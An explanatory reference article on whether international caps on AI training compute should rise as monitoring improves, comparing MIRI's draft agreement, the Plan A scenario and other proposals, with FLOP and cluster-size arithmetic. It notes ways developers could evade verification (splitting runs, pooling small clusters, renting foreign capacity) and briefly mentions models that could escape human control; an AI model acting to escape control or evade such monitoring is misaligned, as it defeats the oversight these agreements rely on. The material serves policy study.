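# Tying the limit on AI training to what monitors can check

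## What the rule says and what it needs monitors to do

A monitoring-linked ceiling is a possible rule for international agreements on artificial intelligence. Under it, the limit on the size of training runs rises only when outside monitors have shown that they have become better at catching violations. Suppose a group of governments bans training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. At first, their monitors can reliably find a secret collection of 1,000 AI chips but would probably miss a smaller one. Two years later, the monitors show in trials that they can find secret collections of 100 chips. A body that all the governments accept certifies the result, and the limit rises to 10^25 operations. If the trials had failed, the limit would have stayed at 10^24.

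Those figures are illustrative. No government has adopted such a rule, and nobody seems to have published an agreement with a schedule that matches training limits to certified levels of detection. Existing proposals contain parts of the rule. Some set a limit and describe how to enforce it, while others work out how to check what a rival's chips are doing and leave the limit to negotiators.

### Training runs and the chips behind them

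Training produces an AI model. Chips process an enormous body of data and adjust the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. The same chips can do both, which is much of the reason they are hard to monitor.

The usual measure of a training run is its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), roughly all the additions and multiplications that the chips perform in producing the finished model. Chips differ in speed, so proposals often count them in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives the H100's peak as 989.4 × 10^12 operations per second, or roughly 10^15. Newer chips count for more, so seven of Nvidia's B300s, in a version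 with a peak of 2,250 × 10^12 operations per second, count as about sixteen H100-equivalents.

Limits on chips are easier to check than limits on data or algorithms, because chips are physical objects, while anyone can copy a dataset or a training method in minutes without leaving a trace. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues for monitoring chips because large clusters can be detected by the space they take up and the power they draw, governments can withhold chips but not ideas, and inspectors can count chips and measure what they do. Production is also concentrated, with TSMC of Taiwan making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The Board concedes that a developer can rent data-centre capacity in another country to get around checks that depend on where chips are or where they were shipped.

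To get from chips to FLOP takes one formula, which *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) gives in nearly this form:

FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. They lose the rest to waiting, mostly for memory and for data from other chips.

Sixteen H100s running at peak speed together perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. At that rate, they would take 63 million seconds, or two years, to reach a limit of 10^24 FLOP. No real training run sustains peak speed, and at 40% utilisation they would take five years.

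Forty per cent is a fair assumption for a skilled team, but it isn't guaranteed. Meta's training of Llama 3.1 reached 38–43% on H100s, a range that *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) adopts for its own estimates. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* treats 30% as a reasonable baseline, which would stretch the five years to nearly seven, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records 21% in steady running, or 18% including the warm-up after restarts. (The Beam team used the faster B300s, so each chip still did more work per second than an H100 at 40%.) On the other hand, an H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a developer who could train entirely in 8-bit would need roughly half the time. Any conversion between chips and FLOP is therefore accurate to within a factor of two or three, and an agreement would have to state its assumptions.

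The larger a secret cluster is, the sooner it can break the limit. At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 1.2 × 10^22 operations in a year, so a thousand of them pass 10^24 in a month and a hundred pass it in under ten months. In the opening example, before the improvement, a cheat whose cluster is just too small for monitors to detect could break the original limit within weeks. After the improvement, the same cheat would need most of a year to reach the original limit and about eight years to reach the new one.

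FLOP can also be estimated from the model's size and the amount of training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* approximates training compute as six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or fragment of a word in the training data). By that estimate, a model with 100 billion active parameters reaches 10^24 FLOP after about 1.7 trillion tokens. Inspectors who can see both the hardware and the developer's description of the run can compare this estimate with the count from the hardware, and a large mismatch would need explaining.

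### Finding hidden clusters and checking declared sites

Talk of "monitoring" usually runs together two abilities, and monitors could be good at one while being hopeless at the other.

Monitors have to find hidden clusters, meaning groups of AI chips that are undeclared and unmonitored. The detection floor measures how well they can do this. It is the size of the smallest hidden cluster that monitors can find with a stated probability within a stated time. The probability and the time matter as much as the size. If monitors take a year to find a cluster of 100 H100s, the cluster has already passed 10^24 FLOP by then.

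Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend finding data centres by tracking chips instead of using satellites to look for suspicious buildings. Monitors would locate the chips once, through declarations and inspections or at the factory, and then make sure that they stay under watch. Covert data centres may be hard to spot, they argue, and advances in distributed training will let many scattered sites act as one, but the chip supply chain is narrow. Under this approach, a detection floor depends mainly on how many chips could go missing between the factory and the declared sites before anybody noticed. The obvious gap is chips sold before the records began.

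Monitors also have to check what happens at declared sites, which are data centres that their owners or governments have reported and opened to monitoring. This is called workload verification, and how hard it is depends on what the agreement allows. If declared chips may only run approved, already trained models, monitors need inference-only verification, which establishes that no training is happening. If some training is allowed, they need training verification, which establishes that each run keeps to its agreed limits. A monitoring-linked ceiling permits training by definition, so it eventually needs training verification.

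One method Scher and Thiergart describe is compute accounting. The site keeps a register of what its chips have done, monitors test the register, and the site then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. If the limit is 10^24 FLOP, a run of that size takes about 700,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation. A site with 10,000 H100s has nearly 88 million chip-hours in a year, so a run that breaks the limit could fit inside 0.8% of its time, and monitors who can vouch for 99% of the site's work can't rule one out. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, they could leave up to 8% unexplained. A higher limit therefore makes this kind of check easier, even though the rule requires monitors to improve before the limit rises.

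Training and inference also overlap more than the definitions suggest. In reinforcement learning, a common late stage of training, the model produces large numbers of trial answers, which is inference, and a separate process uses those answers to update the weights. A monitor who sees only that a set of chips is running a model may not know whether the output is going to customers or to a training process.

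*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem slightly differently, into declared and undeclared *uses* of chips. It groups an unreported job at a known data centre with hidden data centres, because both are undeclared. Dividing by site is more convenient for a monitoring-linked ceiling because declared and undeclared sites require different tools. Inspectors at a declared data centre can look for unreported jobs there, but their access won't reveal a cluster elsewhere.

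### The ceiling and the point where monitoring begins

An agreement that limits AI training needs a ceiling on the computation one run may use. It also needs a lower threshold at which monitoring starts, because monitors who looked only at runs near the ceiling would have no warning before a run crossed it.

The clearest published example comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. It also forbids keeping more than sixteen H100-equivalents together outside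 a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The draft permits training up to 10^24 FLOP, and the thresholds of 10^22 FLOP and sixteen chips mark where monitoring begins. None of these numbers is the smallest amount of computing that monitors can detect. A secret cluster of twenty chips would be illegal under the draft, but monitors might not find it. Reading the sixteen-chip rule as a measure of what monitors can detect would badly overestimate their abilities.

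Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation reach 10^22 FLOP in eighteen days, so a lab could use a legal, unmonitored cluster for a run that requires approval, and no chip monitor would notice. This is probably tolerable, since the same cluster would need five years to reach the 10^24 ceiling. It becomes less tolerable if people can pool such clusters. Ten of them, linked without loss of efficiency, would reach the ceiling in about six months. Links between distant sites do lose efficiency, but Scher and Thiergart expect distributed training to improve, and they conclude that monitors may have to watch even relatively small data centres.

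Tying the ceiling on training runs to monitoring changes the ceiling but can leave the threshold at which monitoring starts unchanged. Governments could raise the largest permitted run to 10^25 FLOP and still monitor every run above 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues allow for changes to their thresholds after an agreement takes effect, but they do not propose raising the ceiling because detection has improved. They defend their numbers mainly by arguing that setting them too high is dangerous when nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous.

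### The position in December 2026

There is no binding international limit on the size of training runs. In 2026, people with the power to slow AI development began to say publicly that they wanted to. On July 28, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. On September 12, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

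In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), endorsed a slower pace of AI development and proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to admitting the evaluators, who check safety practices, report incidents and help assess whether models and training processes are safe. Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training". His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reports that the evaluators had started work by November. It also asks for legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves, but calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable.

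Governments have done less. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition, the pursuit of profit and pushback from President Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", but it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A few days earlier, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The channel is useful in a crisis,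 but it doesn't limit anyone's training. Analysts disagree about whether the talks should aim at limits. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* cites Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Brookings objects that this treats the dialogue as an arms control negotiation.

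Verification tools are at the pilot stage at best. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before use, and Baker and colleagues wrote a year later that many of the technologies had "yet to be built or stress-tested". AI Frontiers, by contrast, argues that human inspectors with full access to the leading labs could verify a slowdown now, without new inventions. The two views are closer than they look, because Scher and Thiergart also think that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, and AI Frontiers would place its inspectors inside known companies. For hidden projects, its plan relies instead on chip sales records, satellite images and electricity data. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are an early trial of the inspectors' role, but they work at one company and by invitation, a much more limited arrangement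 than sending American inspectors to Shenzhen.

Whether governments should want a training limit tied to monitoring depends on three questions. Is the rule coherent, given that better detection might equally be a reason to keep the limit unchanged or lower it? Who would certify that monitoring had improved, and on what evidence? Who gains if monitors are certified as more capable than they are?

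## The case for raising the limit as monitoring improves

A government that lets a rival train AI models up to some limit has to trust either the rival or the monitors. If it trusts neither, the only limit it can safely accept is zero. As the monitors get better, it can allow more training without trusting the rival more. Two hostile governments could both follow this reasoning without agreeing on exactly how dangerous AI is, as long as both think unchecked training is too dangerous to allow.

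Most supporters of raising the limit as monitoring improves have included the idea in larger plans rather than defending it as a separate rule, so distinguishing what they propose from what the rule would add takes some care.

### Plan A's sequence of permissions

The most detailed version of this case is *Plan A* (2026), a year-by-year scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way, until 2040. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which announced the plan, describes it as "what we think should happen, not what will happen".

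The scenario assumes that American leaders choose well, but not that China keeps its word. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten by a contributor to the scenario, explains that the deal has to be "trustless", meaning that each side should benefit even if it expects the other to cheat as much as it can.

The two governments begin by accounting for the chips. They order the few firms that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and each government sends inspectors to check that the firms comply. They trace older chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres' power consumption. According to the plan, these methods should find nearly all of the older chips.

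The chips then go to "whitesites", licensed data centres that the other country's auditors may inspect. Monitoring equipment at each site shows both governments what the chips are doing, and the auditors check that nobody has removed or tampered with the equipment.

At first, Plan A allows the whitesites only to run existing models. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Elizabeth Lui (2026) says the plan starts with inference-only verification and moves to verified training afterwards. In the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek train larger models at the monitored sites, under a limit on how capable the models may be. That limit is the closest Plan A comes to a ceiling tied to monitoring. According to the essay, the two governments raise it together, in equal steps. No global regulator runs the arrangement. Luisa Rodriguez and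 Elizabeth Cox explain in their notes to a podcast episode about the plan that each country regulates its own companies and everyone can verify what the others are doing.

In the mid-2030s, the two countries stop raising the ceiling once models are about as capable as the most brilliant humans. They use these models to work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and go on to superintelligence only when they trust the results.

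In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues note that their scenario puts the international deal before serious domestic regulation, and now suggest that it may be better to start at home. One reason they give is that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. Starting at home would also make monitoring easier, since a government can compel its own companies to open their records.

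### Which steps wait for verification and which for safety

In Plan A, verification determines which activities can be legal. The governments can't confine chips to whitesites until they have found the chips. They can't allow inference while banning training unless monitors can tell the two apart, and they can't let training resume until monitors can check that a run keeps to its limits.

Once training has resumed, safety determines how far it goes. *Introducing Plan A* has the two governments move "as fast as possible without compromising on safety" and pause in the mid-2030s for reasons unrelated to monitoring. According to the plan, secure data centres could hold a model of top human ability even if its goals turned out to be wrong, but they couldn't hold a superintelligence. A better way of counting training operations wouldn't shorten this pause, though a breakthrough in alignment might.

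The way the governments set the rules also supports raising the limit as monitoring improves. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, identifies research sharing as the main mechanism. Each country can see nearly everything the other's AI researchers see, and the two negotiate bans on whatever alarms them. The limit therefore changes mostly in response to what people learn about the models.

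Plan A also limits capability, while the monitoring-linked ceiling limits FLOP. A developer with a better algorithm can exceed a capability limit without using more computation. Monitors would miss this even if they counted every operation correctly, so somebody would also have to test the models.

Plan A therefore supports the literal rule that the limit rises *only* when monitoring has improved, but not the stronger idea that improved monitoring is enough to justify a rise. The opening example of this reference, in which a successful trial led directly to a tenfold increase, relied on the stronger idea.

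*Introducing Plan A* argues for raising the ceiling because waiting has its own risks, the largest being that the deal collapses. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The essay also warns that hidden projects could catch up with a frontier that stands still, and that better chips and algorithms could put dangerous training within reach of anyone with a modest cluster. If an agreement will probably last a decade or two, its members need to learn how to build advanced AI safely in that time, and the essay argues that they will probably need fairly advanced AI to do it. Someone who doubts that AI can do much of the alignment work has less reason to want a rising ceiling, however good the monitors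 are.

### Powering off the chips that nobody can check

Article VII, section 3 of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute requires AI chips to be powered off if monitors can't verify how they are being used. The agreement doesn't tie its ceiling on training runs to monitoring, but this rule for hardware follows similar reasoning.

Suppose a declared site has 10,000 chips and inspectors can reliably monitor 6,000 of them. The monitored chips can run approved models, and the other 4,000 stay off. Confirming that a chip is off is much easier than working out what a running chip is computing, since a chip that draws no power isn't training anything. When engineers extend the monitoring to another thousand chips, the owner can switch those on too, without anyone renegotiating the agreement.

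The draft treats chip factories the same way. Under Article VI, a factory must stop producing AI chips if tracking them isn't feasible or hasn't been set up. Production can resume when the coalition's technical body declares that "acceptable tracking and monitoring measures have been implemented". This is a small example of certification, in which an official finding about monitoring makes a forbidden activity legal. But it is a single yes-or-no test, and the draft has no schedule for permitting more as tracking improves.

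Someone could support both clauses and still reject a monitoring-linked ceiling. If inspectors discover that their equipment was faulty, they can switch the 4,000 chips off again with little lasting effect. But once the ceiling has risen, a more capable model already exists by the time they find a fault, and its owner may have copied it to places the inspectors don't know about. Because mistakes about monitoring are harder to undo when the permission covers training, that permission ought to require stronger evidence.

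### Cheating, shutdowns and exemptions

The main argument for allowing only training that monitors can verify is that developers are more likely to cheat when nobody can check what they do. Under a total ban, any training a monitor detects is a violation. Once some training is legal, the monitor also has to distinguish legal runs from illegal ones, so the same equipment will catch fewer violations.

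A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let G be what a government gains from a violation that goes undetected, L what it loses if monitors catch it, and p the probability that they do. Cheating pays on average when

(1 − p) × G > p × L, or equivalently p < G / (G + L)

If a government values a secret lead in AI three times as much as avoiding the penalty, monitors must catch more than 75% of violations to deter it from cheating. Suppose they would catch 90% under a total ban but only 60% if some training were legal. Allowing that training would then make cheating worthwhile, even if the governments were as honest as before. If better tools later raised the 60% to 80%, the governments could allow the training. These numbers are invented, and real governments don't know precisely how much a secret lead is worth or how likely monitors are to catch a violation. Scher and colleagues also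 expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, and a government that thinks its rival is already cheating has less reason to comply.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, extends the argument from governments to companies. He argues that companies could get around almost any rule that slows AI development by doing "prohibited things with compute that isn't effectively monitored". This includes rules that don't seem to be about computing, such as a mandatory delay before a company may use a new model internally. He proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing among AI research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would check these reports and look for unreported computing. He thinks nearly every way of slowing development needs such a system, unless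 governments are willing to turn the chips off.

The expense of shutting down data centres is a second reason to reward better checks. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably require shutting them down, because the technical tools aren't ready. He argues that the tools "are what would let data centers turn back on", and that having them closer to ready would make a treaty cheaper and more likely. David describes himself as a non-expert, but his reasoning is sound if monitors can't tell training from inference without those tools.

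Verification would cost much less than a shutdown. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial verification hardware for Plan A in the single-digit billions of dollars. At the price Scher and colleagues give for sixteen H100s, about $3 billion would buy 100,000 of them, so the hardware would cost roughly as much as the chips in one to three very large data centres. A shutdown would idle all the data centres. But this is a better argument for allowing inference than for raising the ceiling on training. Stopping inference takes away a service customers already depend on, while stopping training leaves them with the models they have and only denies them improvements.

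More precise checks would also let an agreement make exceptions. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms built into chips, because closer control would let owners use more of their chips for safe purposes and would reduce the number of inspection visits. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by their institute, describes a monitoring system that could distinguish inference from training and check that a site runs only approved models for permitted purposes.

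For people worried about AI, the most important exception to the limit is for safety research. If a rule allowed no more than 10% of a company's computing to go to AI research, a figure Lifland uses as an example, a company with 100,000 chips could use 10,000 of them for it. If auditors can't tell safety research from other AI research, both must share those 10,000 chips, and the company will be tempted to cut the safety work first. If auditors can tell them apart, the limit can apply only to the other research. But equipment that records what ran on a chip doesn't reveal what the work was for. Research on getting models to follow instructions reliably makes them both safer and easier to sell, so somebody would have to decide whether it counts as safety research, and companies would argue that it does.

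### Inference first, or training as well?

Plan A's order relies heavily on inference-only verification, and Lui, writing on December 1, 2026, sees researchers working on these tools tending to favor it too. She cautions against placing "all/most technical and political bets" there. She still sees some use for inference-only verification and isn't asking everyone to go straight to training verification. She notes that inference-only verification could support a coordinated global pause on training, whereas training verification would let some training continue.

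Raising the limit as monitoring improves eventually requires a way to verify training, so the limit could stay at zero if the governments develop only ways to verify inference. Monitors might go from catching 90% of secret training at declared sites to catching 99.9%, which would make the agreement much safer but bring them no closer to supervising a legal training run. The governments would eventually have to choose between keeping the ban and allowing training that nobody could check.

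The usual reply is that training verification is harder, and Lui accepts that it is arguably more demanding. To check inference, monitors can keep a list of approved models, pick some of a site's outputs at random and recompute them. The weights never change, so a result that the approved models can't reproduce is suspicious. In training, the weights change constantly, and monitors have to follow the computation for weeks or months. They also need to know where each run started. Otherwise, a developer could pass off a run of 10^25 FLOP as ten separate runs of 10^24, each picking up the weights where the previous one left off. And the code and data that monitors would want to see are among the things companies most want to keep from competitors. (Plan A would make this last problem easier by opening most AI research to everyone, but a less radical agreement would still face it.)

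That is a good reason to deploy inference-only verification first. Cotra describes Plan A as growing from a crude, rushed stopgap deal into a mature system, and a stopgap has to use whatever works at the time. But it is a weaker reason to delay research on training verification. Suppose that inference-only tools take two years to develop and training verification takes five. A pause that begins in year two would last until year seven if engineers finish the first before starting the second, but only until year five if they work on both from the start.

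Those two extra years matter because of what Lifland calls a "software overhang". If an agreement delays training runs but researchers keep improving their algorithms, unused improvements pile up, and progress could come in a sudden burst when training resumes. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given capability level falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued during a pause, each operation in the first permitted run would achieve as much as 27 operations did before a three-year pause, or 243 before a five-year one. Actual progress would probably be slower, because the pause would limit the training runs researchers use to test new algorithms. But even with a fraction of that progress, the first increase in the limit would raise capability by much more than the added FLOP suggest. Scher and colleagues would restrict the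 research itself, and Lifland would limit the computing available for it, both of which would give monitors more to check.

### Who would pay for better monitoring

Inference verification already has a commercial use, so a company could pay for research on it without expecting any treaty. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes work on cryptographic proofs that a particular response came from a particular model. Its main example is a customer who can't tell whether an intermediary has substituted a cheaper model or an attacker has altered the answer. It also mentions checking compliance with limits on AI development as a further use.

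Customers probably don't need proof that a training run stopped at 10^25 FLOP, so governments would have to create the demand for it. One way is to tie the limit to monitoring. Under a fixed limit, a developer gains nothing from better monitoring and may be worse off, since better monitors catch more violations. If the limit can rise only after monitoring improves, a developer that wants a larger run has a reason to fund the research and let inspectors test their methods at its sites. The factory clause in the draft agreement would have the same effect on chipmakers, because a factory that can't sell chips until it can track them loses money every week.

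The prospect of a higher limit could attract investment in verification. This may be the most distinctive argument for the rule, but it has the least evidence behind it, because no developer has ever worked under such an incentive. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, comes close to making it when he writes that "investments in verification today can shape the political possibilities of tomorrow". His claim is that investment creates political options, while the argument for the rule also requires the prospect of those options to attract investment.

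Raising the limit in steps would at least suit the way engineers expect verification to develop. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* predicts that it will improve incrementally, in both robustness and precision. Amodo has an interest in the matter because it is building a pilot system that checks work by recomputing it, but gradual progress is a modest prediction. Developers could then benefit from a partly finished system instead of waiting for a perfect one. But the two improvements support different changes to the rules: a more precise system can recognise more kinds of permitted work, which supports new exemptions, while a more robust one is harder to fool, which supports larger training runs. An agreement that counted both towards a single FLOP limit could allow larger runs just because monitors had become better at identifying safety research.

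Developers would also be tempted to let others pay for the monitoring, because a higher limit would benefit every company large enough to use it, including those that had contributed nothing. Governments could charge all these companies a fee, perhaps in proportion to the number of chips they own. If the monitoring hardware costs only as much as the chips for a few large data centres, the fee would be small compared with what the companies already spend.

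## The case for letting danger set the limit

Raising the limit when monitoring improves makes sense only if larger training runs would be acceptable once monitors could check them. Many of the people who most want a limit deny that they would be. They would base the limit on how dangerous a model from the largest permitted run could be. In their view, monitoring affects whether governments can enforce the limit, but not where it should be.

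The central objection to a monitoring-linked ceiling is that monitoring a training run perfectly doesn't make the resulting model safe. Inspectors could correctly count every operation in a run of 10^27 FLOP and confirm that the developer did exactly what it had declared, and the run could still produce a model that can escape human control. Trials in which monitors find hidden clusters of 100 chips instead of 1,000 don't show what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could do.

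### MIRI's thresholds

The fullest defence of this view is an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. It explains the numbers in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

MIRI would rather limit what models can do than how much computation goes into training them. But nobody can be sure of a model's abilities until it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. A developer can estimate the FLOP of a run before starting, and monitors can check the figure. But FLOP is only a rough guide to capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using training compute as an initial filter for deciding which models need scrutiny, and warns against using it in isolation. MIRI's draft relies on compute more heavily, banning nearly every run above the ceiling.

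That ceiling, 10^24 FLOP, is slightly below the training compute of some capable models from 2025. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues expect models trained below the ceiling with mid-2025 algorithms to be safe, and they want to leave some room for algorithms to improve. The draft's technical body may allow larger runs for self-driving cars, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. These runs also need oversight, but oversight alone doesn't qualify a run for an exception.

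The limit on post-training is lower, at 10^23 FLOP. Post-training means any further training of a finished model, including one that predates the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of these are free to download. Governments can't recall them, but they can forbid anyone from training them into much better models.

A developer whose training run falls between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must hand over its code, data and an estimate of the run's size. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, after checking that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. The technical body can also ask for copies of the partly trained model and halt the run if the model's abilities look worrying. Models trained with 10^22 FLOP have seemed harmless so far, and hobbyists are unlikely to cross that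 threshold by accident.

The limit of sixteen H100s outside monitored facilities is meant to fit the other numbers. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The second figure is shorter than the earlier estimate of five years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation. To stop people from pooling small clusters, the draft treats chips at different sites as one cluster if they work on a job together or have links faster than 25 gigabits per second.

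### Why the ceiling is so low

Nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself. MIRI doesn't claim that danger begins just above its ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. It calls the ceiling a "gamble" that 10^24 FLOP is too little for superintelligence with the algorithms and data available before the agreement. The threshold of 10^22 FLOP is a second gamble, that illegal research wouldn't make even the unmonitored runs below it dangerous.

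A forecast of a model's dangerous abilities would be better, but scaling laws don't provide one directly. They predict how a model's error at guessing text falls as training computation grows, not whether it can design weapons or run a laboratory. Somebody has to connect that error to performance on tests, and then show that the tests reflect what the model can do in the world. The predictions also depend on algorithms and data staying the same, and both have been improving quickly.

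MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. The analogy is a good argument for stopping, but it doesn't help choose a specific limit. Ignorance alone would justify a limit of 10^23 just as well as one of 10^24. MIRI doesn't go lower because it wants the world to have the most advanced AI possible without a substantial increase in catastrophic risk, and it thinks too low a limit would waste a great deal.

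MIRI seems to have based its limit of 10^24 FLOP mostly on experience. Frontier models in 2025 used far more than that, and MIRI didn't think they were dangerous in the relevant sense. It set the limit lower to leave a margin for error, but better algorithms could use up much of that margin. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year and an agreement takes one or two years to come into force, a run of 10^24 FLOP will by then achieve what took between 3 and 9 × 10^24 when MIRI chose the limit, which is the scale of DeepSeek-V3 or somewhat beyond it. MIRI suspects that recent progress has been much faster than threefold a year. If so, the margin is disappearing while governments decide whether to negotiate.

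Monitoring could still affect MIRI's estimate of the danger in one way. MIRI thinks scaling laws might support solid predictions if a halt were under way and work on algorithms and data had effectively stopped. Governments would need good evidence that the work had stopped, so better monitoring of research could help them judge whether a higher ceiling was safe, though better ways of finding chips wouldn't help much.

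### How little monitoring counted

MIRI acknowledges that higher thresholds are generally easier to monitor. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than a run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000. MIRI took enforcement into account when it chose the sixteen-chip limit, but says it gave enforcement little weight.

MIRI also admits that clusters of sixteen H100s probably can't be monitored reliably. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. MIRI's fallback argument is that a two-year run on sixteen chips would be unprecedentedly long and might attract attention. This is much less reassuring for clusters of eighty chips, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation and which Scher and colleagues would still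 expect to be quite difficult to find.

MIRI has knowingly proposed a ceiling that monitors couldn't fully enforce. Someone who wants monitoring to set the limit would call this a mistake, but MIRI could answer that a cluster is no less dangerous because it is hard to find.

### Other limits

People who broadly agree that danger should set the limit have chosen very different numbers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the thresholds from eight proposals, four of which give figures: the MIRI draft; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025); *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues), a plan to prevent superintelligence for twenty years; and the essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). The table adds an earlier draft treaty from *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023).

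| Proposal | Training banned above | Training regulated above |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |

The 10^25 in the third row may be a threshold for closer scrutiny rather than a ban. Koopmanschap, who co-wrote both papers, lists it as a ban, but in their discussion of thresholds, Al Ramiah and colleagues give it as an example from regulatory proposals in which crossing the line brings closer scrutiny. Existing law uses such numbers in the same way. As a commenter on MIRI's essay pointed out, the European Union's AI Act associates systemic risk with 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model at 10^26. Neither law singles out the scale at which MIRI would ban training.

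The thousandfold range partly reflects disagreement about which dangers the ceiling has to prevent. Aguirre's cap is meant to stop a runaway to superintelligence. He concedes in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the essay, that a cap on computation, unless quite low, is unlikely to prevent AI capable of serious disruption. He would deal with that risk through strict liability and safety regulation. He picked 10^27 because it was larger than any training run at the time, and says that a better understanding of scaling might justify a different number. MIRI also aims to prevent superintelligence, but sets its ceiling below the existing frontier as a precaution. MIRI notes that someone worried about job losses might want a limit that prevents any improvement.

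The higher ceilings are also far easier to enforce. At 40% utilisation, a cheat would need about 80,000 H100s to pass 10^27 FLOP within a year, but only about 80 to pass 10^24. Scher and colleagues' estimates suggest that the larger cluster would be fairly easy to find and the smaller one very hard. If the limit depended on what monitors can check, a ceiling near 10^27 might be defensible now, while 10^24 might not be. But being easier to enforce doesn't make 10^27 safe, and Aguirre and MIRI could both be wrong about where the danger starts.

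### What would allow a higher limit

A limit based on danger can still rise, but only on evidence of safety. Under the procedure in the *Appendixes* to Aguirre's essay, an international agency could lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if that is "deemed safe and advisable". His example of sufficient evidence is a provable safety guarantee, something like a mathematical proof that the system will stay within specified bounds. Under Miotti's draft treaty, the parties would review the ban every year, the threshold would be expected to fall as algorithms improve, and an agency could lift it on "compelling evidence" that the agency can build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

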